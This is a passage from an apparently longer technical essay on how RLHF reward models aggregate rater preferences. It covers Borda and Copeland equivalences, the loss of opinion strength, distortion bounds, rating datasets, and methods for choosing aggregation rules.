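A developer who trains a reward model on pairwise choices has already picked a pooling rule, usually without meaning to. With plenty of data and a flexible model, standard training ranks outputs by their Borda scores. If the developer first reduces each pair to the majority's choice, the same training ranks outputs by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Both versions lose most of the information about how strongly raters feel.

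### From the Bradley-Terry loss to Borda

In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers output y to output z with probability g(r(y) − r(z)), where r is an output's reward and g(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) is the logistic curve. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each choice is

log(1 + e<sup>−(r(winner) − r(loser))</sup>)

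The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the winner's is 3 higher, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower.

Raters disagree, so no set of rewards can fit every choice. To see what compromise training reaches, suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both outputs in each pair independently from the same pool, and lets each output take any reward. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z.

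1. Raising y's reward a little lowers the loss on comparisons that y wins and increases it on those that y loses. For a rival z, the net effect is proportional to g(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, these effects cancel out for each output. Averaged over rivals from the pool, y's predicted share therefore equals its actual share, and that actual average is y's Borda score.
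3. Let f(t) be the average predicted share for an output with reward t. The logistic curve always rises, so f does too.
4. Every output's Borda score is therefore f(r(y)), and an output has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its history. Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in 1929, in a paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) rediscovered it, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it, all assuming that choices follow the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later applied it to RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the comparisons without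 a separate reward model.

The table applies the result to the five wedding toasts.

| Toast | Average share preferring it to a rival | Fitted reward | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, plain | 75% | 0.93 | 3 |
| A, joke | 60% | 0.36 | 4 |
| C, poem | 55% | 0.18 | 2 |
| D, dull | 35% | −0.54 | 1 |
| E, dull | 25% | −0.93 | 0 |

The fit matches each toast's average share, but not necessarily its share in any particular pair. The fitted rewards give the joke a 36% chance of beating the plain toast, although 60% of the raters prefer the joke.

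Real reward models can't set each output's reward independently, because they calculate rewards from shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For these models, the match with Borda no longer holds. Such a model can contradict a unanimous preference, as in the earlier example of humour and warmth. It can also contradict the pairwise majorities, even when they form a consistent ranking that the model could represent. The proof covers a wide family of convex losses, so switching to another common loss doesn't fix the problem.

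### Majority labels and Copeland

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every P(y, z) is then 1 or 0, and its average over equally common rivals is the share of rivals that y beats by majority. The four steps still apply, so the fitted rewards rank outputs by number of majority wins, which is Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and recommend the method when developers have several labels per pair.

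Among the toasts, the joke beats each of the other four by three votes to two, so it ranks first. The loss keeps falling as the joke's reward rises, so no finite reward minimizes the loss. A small penalty on the square of each reward keeps the rewards finite without changing the order.

Majority labels discard even more information than Borda does, since a 51 to 49 vote counts the same as a 99 to 1 vote. They also don't fix the failures that come from shared features. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in the features, any rule based only on majority verdicts can contradict a unanimous preference. They construct a variant of Copeland's rule that avoids this by considering only rankings that respect every unanimous preference.

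### Does one label per pair respect the majority?

Critics of RLHF often object that Borda can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins under Borda by seven points to six.

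Xiao and colleagues reply that standard practice avoids this problem. They assume developers pay for only one label per pair, since a second would double the cost. The share of labels favoring an output in each pair is then already 1 or 0, so Borda and Copeland give the same ranking. If one output beats every other in these labels, it gets the highest reward.

The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in it is the single rater who labeled the pair. Suppose a developer assigns each pair of wedding toasts to one of the five raters at random. The joke beats every rival in the labels with probability 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 13%. The plain toast does so with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 × 1, or 24%. The reward model will fit the labels in both cases. But the plain toast is almost twice as likely as the joke to be unbeaten in those labels, even though a majority of the raters prefer the joke to it.

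A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If different raters label similar pairs under different prompts, the model in effect has several labels for one comparison, and the share favouring one output can again fall between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with majority rule as largely incidental. They also show that labels can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. All three outputs then get the same reward, even though every label comparing A with B favours A.

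### What happens to a strong opinion?

Suppose one rater in ten prefers output A to output B by 10 units, while the other nine prefer B by 0.5. The average opinion favours A by (10 − 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. If everyone answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, the rater with the strong opinion picks A almost every time and the others pick it 38% of the time. A's win rate is therefore

0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.38 ≈ 0.44

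and the reward model puts B ahead by 0.24.

This happens because the logistic curve barely rises beyond a difference of 5 units. If the strong rater preferred A by 1,000 units instead of 10, A's win rate would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points. A's supporters can't win unless they make up about 20% of the raters, however strong their opinions are.

More erratic raters would produce a better result here. If the noise in everyone's choices were ten times as wide, a preference of 10 units would have the effect that 1 unit has now. The curve is nearly straight over that range, so A would win 51% of comparisons. With no noise, A would win only 10%.

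More data can't correct the error, because A's win rate would also be 44% if every rater preferred B by 0.24. The comparisons would look the same, but the average opinion would favour B. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for any choice curve that isn't a straight line. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn which output has the highest average opinion when there are several types of rater and the comparisons are anonymous.

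They also give an example in which flattening favours a mediocre output. Three equally large groups judge short, medium and long summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons and get the highest reward.

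### Why other scoring rules need more than pairs

Borda is the only scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise counts alone. To prove this, we can construct two panels with the same pairwise counts and check which ways of assigning points to ranks give both panels the same result.

1. Take any three neighbouring places in a ranking, worth s<sub>k</sub>, s<sub>k+1</sub> and s<sub>k+2</sub> points. Fill them with outputs X, Y and Z, and fix the places of all other outputs.
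2. In one panel, two raters order the three as Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. In another panel, the two raters order them as X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X. In both panels the raters split one to one on every pair among the three, and all comparisons with other outputs are identical. The pairwise counts are therefore the same.
3. In the first panel, X earns 2s<sub>k+1</sub> and Y earns s<sub>k</sub> + s<sub>k+2</sub>. In the second panel, they swap totals. Unless these totals are equal, X is ahead of Y in one panel and behind in the other.
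4. The middle place must therefore be worth exactly halfway between its neighbours. This applies to every three neighbouring places, so all the steps are equal, which is Borda.

If other outputs would beat X and Y, we can add the same extra raters to both panels. Half of them rank X first and Y second, half do the reverse, and they rotate the order of the remaining outputs. With enough of these raters, X wins in one panel and Y in the other.

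For example, with five outputs and the top three places, the best-worst rule gives X 1 point in the first panel and 1.5 in the second. A table of pairwise wins can't show which panel produced it.

This matters because developers often have rankings and break them into pairs. Xiao and colleagues quote the InstructGPT paper, in which labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and the developers turned each ranking into every possible pair, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. If the developer then pools the pairs without recording which ranking they came from, the responses' places in each ranking can't be recovered, and Borda is the only scoring rule that can still be applied.

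A developer who keeps the rankings can use points other than Borda's without changing the loss. If every rater ranks the same slate, and two outputs are in places worth s<sub>k</sub> and s<sub>l</sub> points, with s<sub>k</sub> the higher, the developer can count the comparison as 1/2 + (s<sub>k</sub> − s<sub>l</sub>)/2 of a win for the higher output and the rest as a win for the lower one. An output's total fractional wins over all its rivals then increase linearly with its points, so by the same argument as for Borda, the fitted rewards rank outputs by those points. Under the best-worst rule, first place counts as 0.75 of a win over a middle place and a full win over last place, while two middle places tie.

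### Near-duplicates and the choice of rivals

An output's Borda score is its average win rate against the pool, so the developer can change the ranking by changing the pool. If the pool contained only the joke, the plain toast and the poem, the joke would come first. Adding the two dull toasts, which nobody ranks above the plain toast, puts the plain toast ahead.

Near-duplicates have the same kind of effect, and language models produce a lot of them. Suppose the pool contains eight versions of the plain toast instead of one, and raters are evenly split between any two of them. Each version now wins 59% of its comparisons on average, down from 75%, because most of its comparisons are even splits with other versions. The joke still wins 60% and moves into first place, although no rater's opinion has changed.

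Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It represents each output as a point in a space where similar outputs are close together, and gives each output a weight equal to the share of the space nearer to it than to any other output. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both outputs, and a small penalty keeps rewards from growing too large. Eight nearly identical toasts then share roughly the weight that one had, so adding another hardly changes the rewards. The guarantee holds only if raters' preferences change smoothly across the space. It also depends on the developer's measure of similarity. If that measure treats a warm toast and a sarcastic one as near-duplicates because they share most of their words, the weights will be wrong.

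Even without duplicates, the pool can change which output gets the highest reward. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half of the raters value three outputs at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second output has the highest average, 5, and gets the highest reward when the third makes up 2% of the pool. If the third output's share rises to 4%, the first output gets a higher reward than the second, even though its average is only 4.5.

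They found a similar problem in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. After they estimated each political group's opinions, Borda ranked "not too likely" first, while the average opinion ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in the pool of rival answers changed Borda's winner.

### The worst case for RLHF and Nash learning

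Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad these errors can get, measured by the distortion, or worst-case ratio. They assume unlimited comparisons and the same kind of noise as Alipour and Goyal. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and a person who values two outputs d apart chooses the one they value more with probability g(βd).

Their results depend on how much the curve flattens. Its slope is β/4 where two opinions are equal, while its average slope from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1 is g(β) − 1/2. The ratio of the two is

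R = (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

With only one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below R when there are many outputs. Suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of people value output A at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value A at 0 and every other output at 0.01. The rare strong preferences and the common weak ones then balance, so every comparison splits evenly. A's average value is 2.5 times that of any other output, but the comparisons don't distinguish A from the rest.

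Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a model whose outputs people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other model the developer allows, and it does so without fitting rewards.

1. The model with the highest average opinion is among the allowed rivals, so people prefer the Nash model's outputs to that model's at least half of the time.
2. If the two models' average opinions are a and b, the Nash model's win rate is at most 1/2 + (β/4)a − (g(β) − 1/2)b.
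3. Since the win rate is at least 1/2, b/a is at most R.

For standard RLHF, the answer depends on whether the developer limits how far training can move the model from its original version.

| Method | No limit on movement, β = 5 | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.5 | at least 2.5 at β = 5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 at β = 5 |
| RLHF | at most 6.4 | can grow exponentially with β |

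Without a limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most R², and at least close to β when β is large. For full rankings, Alipour and Goyal prove a tighter bound of 5.1 when β = 5.

When training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, the comparison data may consist mostly of outputs that the model can hardly produce. Suppose β = 10, and almost everyone values output C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If 99.995% of the outputs in the pool are C, nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. B wins 0.025% of its comparisons with C, because its few supporters almost always choose it, and A wins 0.022%. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, although A's average opinion is 500 times as high and 73% of people prefer A to B. If the original model almost never produces C, training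 under this limit moves it from A to B.

In this case RLHF gives a strong minority far too much weight. When two unpopular outputs are each compared with a very popular rival, raters who mildly favor one of them hardly ever choose it over the rival, so a handful of committed supporters can decide which of the two does better.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the developer samples the two outputs in a pair in a correlated way. They say this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparison data match what the original model produces. Halpern and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up, co-authored by Haghtalab, that describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

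Nash learning can miss strong opinions even though it has the best worst-case guarantee. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks an output with certainty if majorities prefer it to every rival, and otherwise picks at random among the strongest contenders. This rule would choose the joke among the toasts, the medium-length summary, and output B in the example where one rater in ten strongly prefers A.

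### Asking how much better

Developers can recover some of the missing intensity by asking raters how strongly they hold their preferences, but this again gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove that reason by reducing each report to a vote for one side or the other.

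Grades such as "better" and "much better" are the simplest option. Besides Llama 2's hand-set margins, Afsharrad and colleagues describe developers who multiply the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, or who treat four grades as probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Their own method learns the boundaries between grades. It models the chance that a rater gives grade k or lower as g(ζ<sub>k</sub> − d), where d is the difference in reward and ζ<sub>k</sub> is the upper boundary of grade k. On new data, its predictions were within one grade of the rater's answer about 85% of the time.

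In the earlier example, one rater prefers A by 10 units and nine prefer B by 0.5. Suppose raters say "much better" when their noisy impression of the gap exceeds 3 units. They then call A much better in about 12.6% of answers and B much better in 6.8%, so the developer can see from the grades that A has more enthusiastic supporters. But the model fits a single difference in reward for all raters. With these boundaries, B's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.10, but B still wins.

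Grades, like ratings on any bounded scale, can identify the share of opinions beyond the last boundary if raters agree on what the labels mean, but they can't identify how far beyond it those opinions lie.

### Asking the same person twice

Another approach is to record which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of such answers to estimate how much the difference between two outputs varies across people, then adjust the predicted win rate for that variance. This adds the next term of a Taylor series, so it works best when the variance is modest.

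The adjusted formula works poorly in the example with one strong rater. Given the true variance of 9.9 and the true average difference of 0.55, it predicts a win rate of 33% for A, while the actual rate is 44%. Working backwards from the actual rate to the average difference also fails, because the formula gives 44% for three average differences, about −2.3, 0.16 and 1.85. If the tail is heavy enough, the variance is infinite, so there is no finite value to estimate.

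*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gets much stronger results by assuming more. It assumes that each rater's opinion of an output is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can find two outputs that differ in any chosen combination of those features. The method estimates the moments of the raters' weights, starting with the average.

1. Choose a random direction in the space of features, and ask a new rater to compare two outputs that differ in that direction.
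2. If the rater prefers the output further along the direction, record the direction. Otherwise record zero.
3. For any one rater, the average record over all directions would point the same way as the rater's weights. Its length would be a constant that is the same for everyone, 1/π when there are two features.
4. Averaging the records over many raters and dividing by that constant therefore gives the raters' average weights.

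This is consistent with the proof that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average opinion, because Ge and colleagues give every rater's weights a total length of 1, which assumes that everyone feels equally strongly overall. If humour were the only feature, and one rater in ten valued it at 10 and the rest at −0.5, the true average would be 0.55. The method would treat these weights as 1 and −1 and report an average of −0.8.

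One answer per person isn't enough to show how divided the raters are, but two are enough to identify the whole mix of opinions. Single answers determine the average and all the other odd moments. The even moments, including the variance, are averages of products of two odd quantities, and the developer can estimate those products from two answers by the same person.

A single graded answer can also be enough. If two equal camps have opposite views on humour, half of the raters will strongly prefer the funnier of two equally warm toasts, but almost nobody will strongly prefer the warmer of two equally funny ones. These answers identify the full distribution for almost any boundary between weak and strong preferences, again assuming that all raters feel equally strongly overall and apply the same boundary.

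These methods can therefore identify a tail within one person's opinions. Someone who would give up ten units of warmth for one unit of humour must value humour ten times as much, and a developer can estimate that ratio from their comparisons. The methods can't identify a tail that comes from some people caring more about everything, because the model rules it out. A developer would need a unit that means the same to different people to identify that kind of tail. Payments like those Whitfill and Slocum collected are one candidate, though a given sum matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one.

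## How do the rules compare on real data, and can data choose the rule?

The best points for each place depend on how opinions are distributed, so a developer would like to know the distribution of real opinions about AI outputs. PRISM and DICES, two public datasets of human judgements, provide only part of this information. Neither includes an estimate of how heavy the tails are, and there seems to be no published tail index for opinions about AI outputs.

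### What real ratings reveal about the tail

PRISM's slider scores have spikes at 1, 50 and 100 and are smooth in between, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The spike at 50 comes from participants who left the slider where it started. The spikes at the ends could mean that many opinions lie beyond the scale, or that some people like to drag a slider to the end.

PRISM can't show the tail across raters either, because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely saw the same answer. Only 40 combinations of prompt and answer have scores from more than one person. None has more than eight raters, which is enough to show disagreement but too few to estimate how quickly a tail falls off. Across the 40, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. One of the two with eight raters, a chatbot's polite reply to "hello", received scores from 21 to 100.

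The dataset is more informative about error. Half of the repeat scores described earlier differed by 1 point or less, but the average difference was 5.8. If errors were normally distributed, the average would be only 1.2 times the median, so the large gap is further evidence that rating error is heavy-tailed. The true error is probably larger, because participants usually saw the identical answers side by side and could match the sliders.

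Ratings from a language model may not fill the gaps well, because their distribution can differ from that of human ratings. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants scored the answers they chose about 28 points higher than the ones they rejected, while a language model acting as judge separated the same answers by about 5 points. Part of this difference is built in, because participants continued with the answer they had scored highest, so their 28 points include personal tastes and slips that no judge could predict. When DeepSeek reviewed scientific papers in *PRAIB*, its scores clustered at 2 and 8, with 58.6% of them at 8, and scores clustered this way are a poor guide to the shape of human opinion.

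Unlike PRISM, DICES has many people rate the same conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, then removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Raters could answer only "No", "Yes" or "Unsure", so their answers don't distinguish mild concern from outrage.

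This design yields 36,400 judgements per question, enough to measure a tail if the scale were open-ended. In the units used earlier, where half of all opinions lie within one unit of the centre, about 36 judgements would fall beyond ten units if opinions followed a Laplace distribution, and about 170 if they followed a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Because each person gives 350 answers, researchers could also tell whether the extremes come from particular conversations or from people who feel strongly about everything.

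### How often do the rules disagree?

On the datasets where researchers have compared several rules, the rules mostly agree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* ranks 21 language models in several ways, including by average score, average win rate and a Bradley-Terry-style fit. The Kendall correlations between the rankings range from 0.8 to 1.0. At 0.8, two rankings put 21 of the 210 pairs of models in opposite orders. The rankings differed mainly in the middle of the list. Standardising each participant's scores made almost no difference.

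Changing the raters also changed the rankings a lot. One version of Llama dropped seven places when the ranking used only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when it used only participants in Africa.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* compares five versions of a small Llama model. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry and Plackett–Luce all rank them in the same order. The judges agreed only weakly, since the top version beat the others about 58% of the time and the bottom version about 44%. The orders probably match because there are enough rankings for the noise to average out.

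Both comparisons rank whole models over many prompts, which averages out the answers on which the rules are most likely to differ, such as a joke that most people enjoy and a few find insulting. The rules will probably disagree more when a developer is choosing between answers to a single prompt.

### An experiment with eight jokes

*Optimal Social Choice Functions* tests scoring rules on human ratings, but of jokes written by people rather than by AI. The ratings come from the Jester dataset, which contains 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10. The experiment used the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 users who had rated all eight.

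The researchers formed 100 training panels of 100 users each and searched for the points that gave the winning jokes the highest total rating. The search took 23.6 hours. They then divided the remaining users into 406 test panels of 100 and applied each rule using only the users' rankings. The points for eight places, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, were as follows:

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
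|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Borda | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Harmonic | 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3-approval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned points are close to the best-worst rule. They stress first and last place even more than the points for the raters' own average under a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. With eight outputs, those points give second place 0.69. The learned points would make sense if a typical user loved one joke, hated another and felt lukewarm about the other six, which is possible even on a bounded scale.

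The results on the test panels don't support that explanation. Distortion is the ratio of the best joke's total to the winner's total. It averaged below 1.009 for the learned, Borda and harmonic rules, and Borda did slightly better than the learned rule. The average was 1.0113 for 3-approval, which gives one point to each of a user's top three jokes. In the worst panels, distortion reached about 1.1 for the first three rules and 1.15 for 3-approval. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* attributes the learned rule's slightly worse result to overfitting. The number of training panels needed grows with the inverse square of the loss a developer will tolerate, and 100 panels is far fewer than the theory recommends.

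The harmonic points are very different from Borda's, but the two rules did about equally well. The most likely reason is that some jokes were clearly funnier than others, so most reasonable rules picked the same winner from 100 users' ratings.

As with the simulated uniform opinions, the ratios also make the rules look better than they should. The experiment shifted the ratings to run from 0 to 20, which moves the ratios closer to 1. Suppose the best joke averages 12 and a rule's winner averages 11.89, a ratio of 1.009. If the eight jokes together average 11, the rule has achieved 89% of the possible gain over picking a joke at random, but if they average 11.8, it has achieved less than half. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* doesn't report the average of all eight jokes, and it calls the experiment's results "merely suggestive".

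### Choosing the most consistent rule

The joke experiment needed numerical ratings to learn the points. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes Aggregation by Consistency, a method that can choose a rule using only rankings.

1. Assign each rater to one of two groups by a coin flip.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, which gives two rankings per rule.
3. Measure the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings, counting a pair that is tied in either one as half a disagreement. Otherwise a rule could look consistent by tying everything.
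4. Repeat with new random splits, and keep the rule with the smallest average distance.

Suppose a third of the raters rank three outputs as A, B, C, a third as A, C, B, and a third as B, C, A. Under plurality, A has two thirds of the first places, B has one third and C has none, so two large groups will almost always produce the same ranking. Under veto, each output is last for exactly a third of the raters. If one group has more than its share of the raters who put C last, the other must have fewer, so the two rankings contradict each other. The method chooses plurality because, in this case, the first places distinguish the outputs.

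If the order below first place is pure noise, the method selects plurality once there are enough raters, and if every ranking is reversed, it selects the reversed rule. It can also search over all possible ways of assigning points to ranks instead of a short list of rules. Finding the most consistent points exactly is computationally hard, but a random search with ten splits worked well in practice.

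In simulations where 100 raters each ranked 10 of 100 items, the most consistent rule was also the closest to the truth. This was Kemeny's rule when the rankings followed a Mallows model and the Plackett–Luce fit when they followed a Plackett–Luce model.

The real data in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* come from peer review, elections and sport. One test used astronomers' scores of proposals for telescope time. There were 119 proposals with six to eight scores each, and the test split each proposal's scores into two halves 1,000 times.

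| Pooling rule | Share of pairs in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.371 |
| Maximum | 0.409 |
| Minimum | 0.444 |

A random ordering would disagree on half of the pairs. The mean's advantage over the median is about 49 of 7,021 pairs, and ties may explain part of it, since the median of a few coarse scores ties more often than their mean. The table has no separate test of trimming because each half had three or four scores, and dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest gives the median.

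Rankings for another telescope, the Atacama Large Millimeter Array, allow a better comparison of scoring rules. In each of two rounds, more than 1,600 reviewers ranked ten proposals each. Borda was about as consistent as the best set of points the search found. The best-worst rule was less consistent than Borda but more so than plurality or veto alone. Kemeny's rule did notably worse than Borda, though the researchers stopped its search after 15 minutes per split.

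Trimmed Borda, which drops each proposal's highest and lowest rank, also gave less consistent results between halves of the panel than ordinary Borda did. The test slightly disadvantages trimming, because a proposal with ten reviewers has only about five in each half, so dropping two ranks discards 40% of them, compared with 20% on the full panel. In general, the method finds the rule that is most consistent for panels half the real size.

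No single rule was the most consistent on every dataset. In 21 of 25 US city elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves of every split tried, but it wasn't always the same rule. In Formula One, where each race acts as a voter, the recent official points system was more consistent than Borda. That system has much larger steps near the top, with 25, 18 and 15 points for the first three places and none below tenth.

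### A consistent rule can be wrong

The argument for consistency relies on an analogy with statistical estimates. The average squared difference between two independent estimates is twice their variance. If the estimates are unbiased, variance is the only source of error, so the most consistent estimate is also the most accurate. If they are biased, the average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Comparing two halves of a panel can't reveal this bias because both halves share it.

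*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* deals with bias by allowing only rules that treat all raters alike and all items alike. This excludes a rule that always returns the same ranking, even though such a rule is perfectly consistent, but it still allows rules that ignore a strong minority.

In the earlier example, 95 raters give output A +1, five give it −40, and everyone gives output B 0. A's average is −1.05, so B should win if the target is the panel's average opinion. Suppose we split the panel into two halves of 50. A's median is +1 in both halves however the five objectors are divided, so the median always picks A. The mean picks B in a half with two or more objectors and A otherwise, so the halves disagree when the objectors split 5–0 or 4–1, which happens in 36% of splits. Aggregation by Consistency would therefore choose the median, even though it always picks the wrong output here and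 the mean picks the right one on the full panel.

Even with a larger panel of 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the method would have no basis for preferring the right rule, because the mean almost never gives conflicting results either and the two rules practically tie.

Consistency is a much better guide when the goal is to measure a shared standard and extreme ratings are errors. The rule whose results change least between halves of the data is then usually the one least affected by noise. So checking consistency can help a developer choose a rule after deciding that strong dissent is noise, but it can't help make that decision.

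### When one ranking can't suit everyone

When raters disagree, it is sometimes best to offer several outputs instead of looking for one winner. Among PRISM's participants in the United States, even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the slates that included it, where each slate had up to four models.

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to LMArena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. They assume that a user tries the top few models and keeps the best one, so the top few should include something for everyone. Their criterion is local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if there is no excluded model that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on the list. A full ranking is locally stable if its top-k list is locally stable for every k.

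Suppose 60% of users rank six models as a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Bradley-Terry ranks them a to f, so its top three are a, b and c. But 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three, so the list is unstable. Replacing c with f would make it stable. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same pairwise win rates, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. The list a, b, c is stable for that population, but a method that uses only the win rates can't distinguish the two populations.

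Their mechanism therefore asks each user for several comparisons, roughly in proportion to k, and builds the list in rounds.

1. Find a lottery over small sets of models such that, on average, few users prefer any one outside model to everything in the set drawn.
2. From the sets in the lottery, pick the one that satisfies the most users. A user is satisfied if they like its best model at least as much as the best model in a quarter of the sets drawn from the lottery.
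3. Add that set to the list, then repeat for the unsatisfied users with a set about half as large.

The first set takes up half the list. For any one excluded model, the users who are satisfied by the set but prefer that model to everything in it make up at most 8/k of all users. At most a quarter of users go on to the second round, where the limit is 4/k, and the limit keeps halving in later rounds. The limits add up to 16/k, plus a small allowance for sampling error. Turning lists of different lengths into one ranking multiplies this by four, to 64/k. The guarantee is therefore empty for short leaderboards, since 64/k is below 100% only when k is above 64.

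The case for using the mechanism on real leaderboards depends on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models in a release of LMArena data and calculated a Bradley-Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They treated each category as a group of users whose rankings scatter around that category's ranking. The Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable in the two settings where users in a group largely agreed.

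| Chance that a user orders two neighbouring models in the group's ranking as the group does | Unstable lists under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| 91% | top 4 and top 5 |
| 67% | top 5 |
| 53% | none |

The new rankings were stable in every case. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time for the users not yet satisfied, did slightly better than the version with the guarantee. It is still unclear how often the problem affects actual users. The same person may ask about both code and poetry, and a ranking for a whole category hides any disagreement within it.

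Local stability also protects groups according to their size, regardless of how strong their opinions are. The 40% who prefer f count the same whether they find the other models slightly worse or unusable. A group of 5% is protected only if the list has more than 20 items. If the developer can release only one output, then k = 1 and every choice is stable.

### A procedure for choosing a rule

A developer can combine these ideas into a procedure that checks for bias as well as noise.

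1. Fix the target before looking at any results. The target might be the panel's average opinion, a wider population's average, the typical opinion, a shared standard, or a list with something for everyone. Deciding early stops anyone from choosing the rule that favours a preferred output.
2. Collect some ratings that can show the tail. A pilot group should rate whole slates on an open-ended scale, then rate the same slates again some weeks later.
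3. Compare a few candidate rules on held-out raters. Apply each rule to one part of the panel, and judge its winner by the target, using the ratings of the other part.
4. Report the slates on which the leading rules pick different outputs.

If the target is the panel's average, the developer can calculate the points for each place directly from the pilot, by sorting each rater's outputs by their first ratings and then averaging the *second* ratings at each place. For example, the first ratings for five places might average 40, 12, 5, −2 and −30, and the second ratings 25, 10, 5, 0 and −15. The first ratings exaggerate the gaps because some outputs reached the top or bottom through error. The second ratings avoid this problem if errors on the two occasions are independent. With first place worth 1 point and last place worth 0, second place gets (10 + 15)/(25 + 15) = 0.625 points. If removing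 the single most extreme rater changes this figure a lot, the pilot is too small for ratings this heavy-tailed.

The held-out comparison corrects Aggregation by Consistency's mistake with the five objectors. When one half of the panel picks the output and the other half rates it, the median's choice averages −1.05. The mean's choice averages −0.44, because the mean picks B in 82% of splits. The comparison therefore favors the mean, even though its choices are less consistent.

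When tails are heavy, this comparison needs many slates, because a few ratings can decide the result for any single slate. The developer should also learn points on one set of prompts and test them on another, because the joke experiment shows how easily learned points overfit. If the target is a shared standard, questions with known answers can replace the held-out ratings.

Averages over held-out raters can still hide harm to a minority. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* ran a similar test, in which small panels of participants chose a model by average rating and the researchers measured how well it suited others. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the US population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Results for each large group should therefore appear next to the overall average.

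For each slate in the final step, the developer can list the competing winners, their margins and the raters who objected. The entry for the five wedding toasts would show that three rules each pick a different winner, and that two of the five raters put the joke last, so someone can ask them why.
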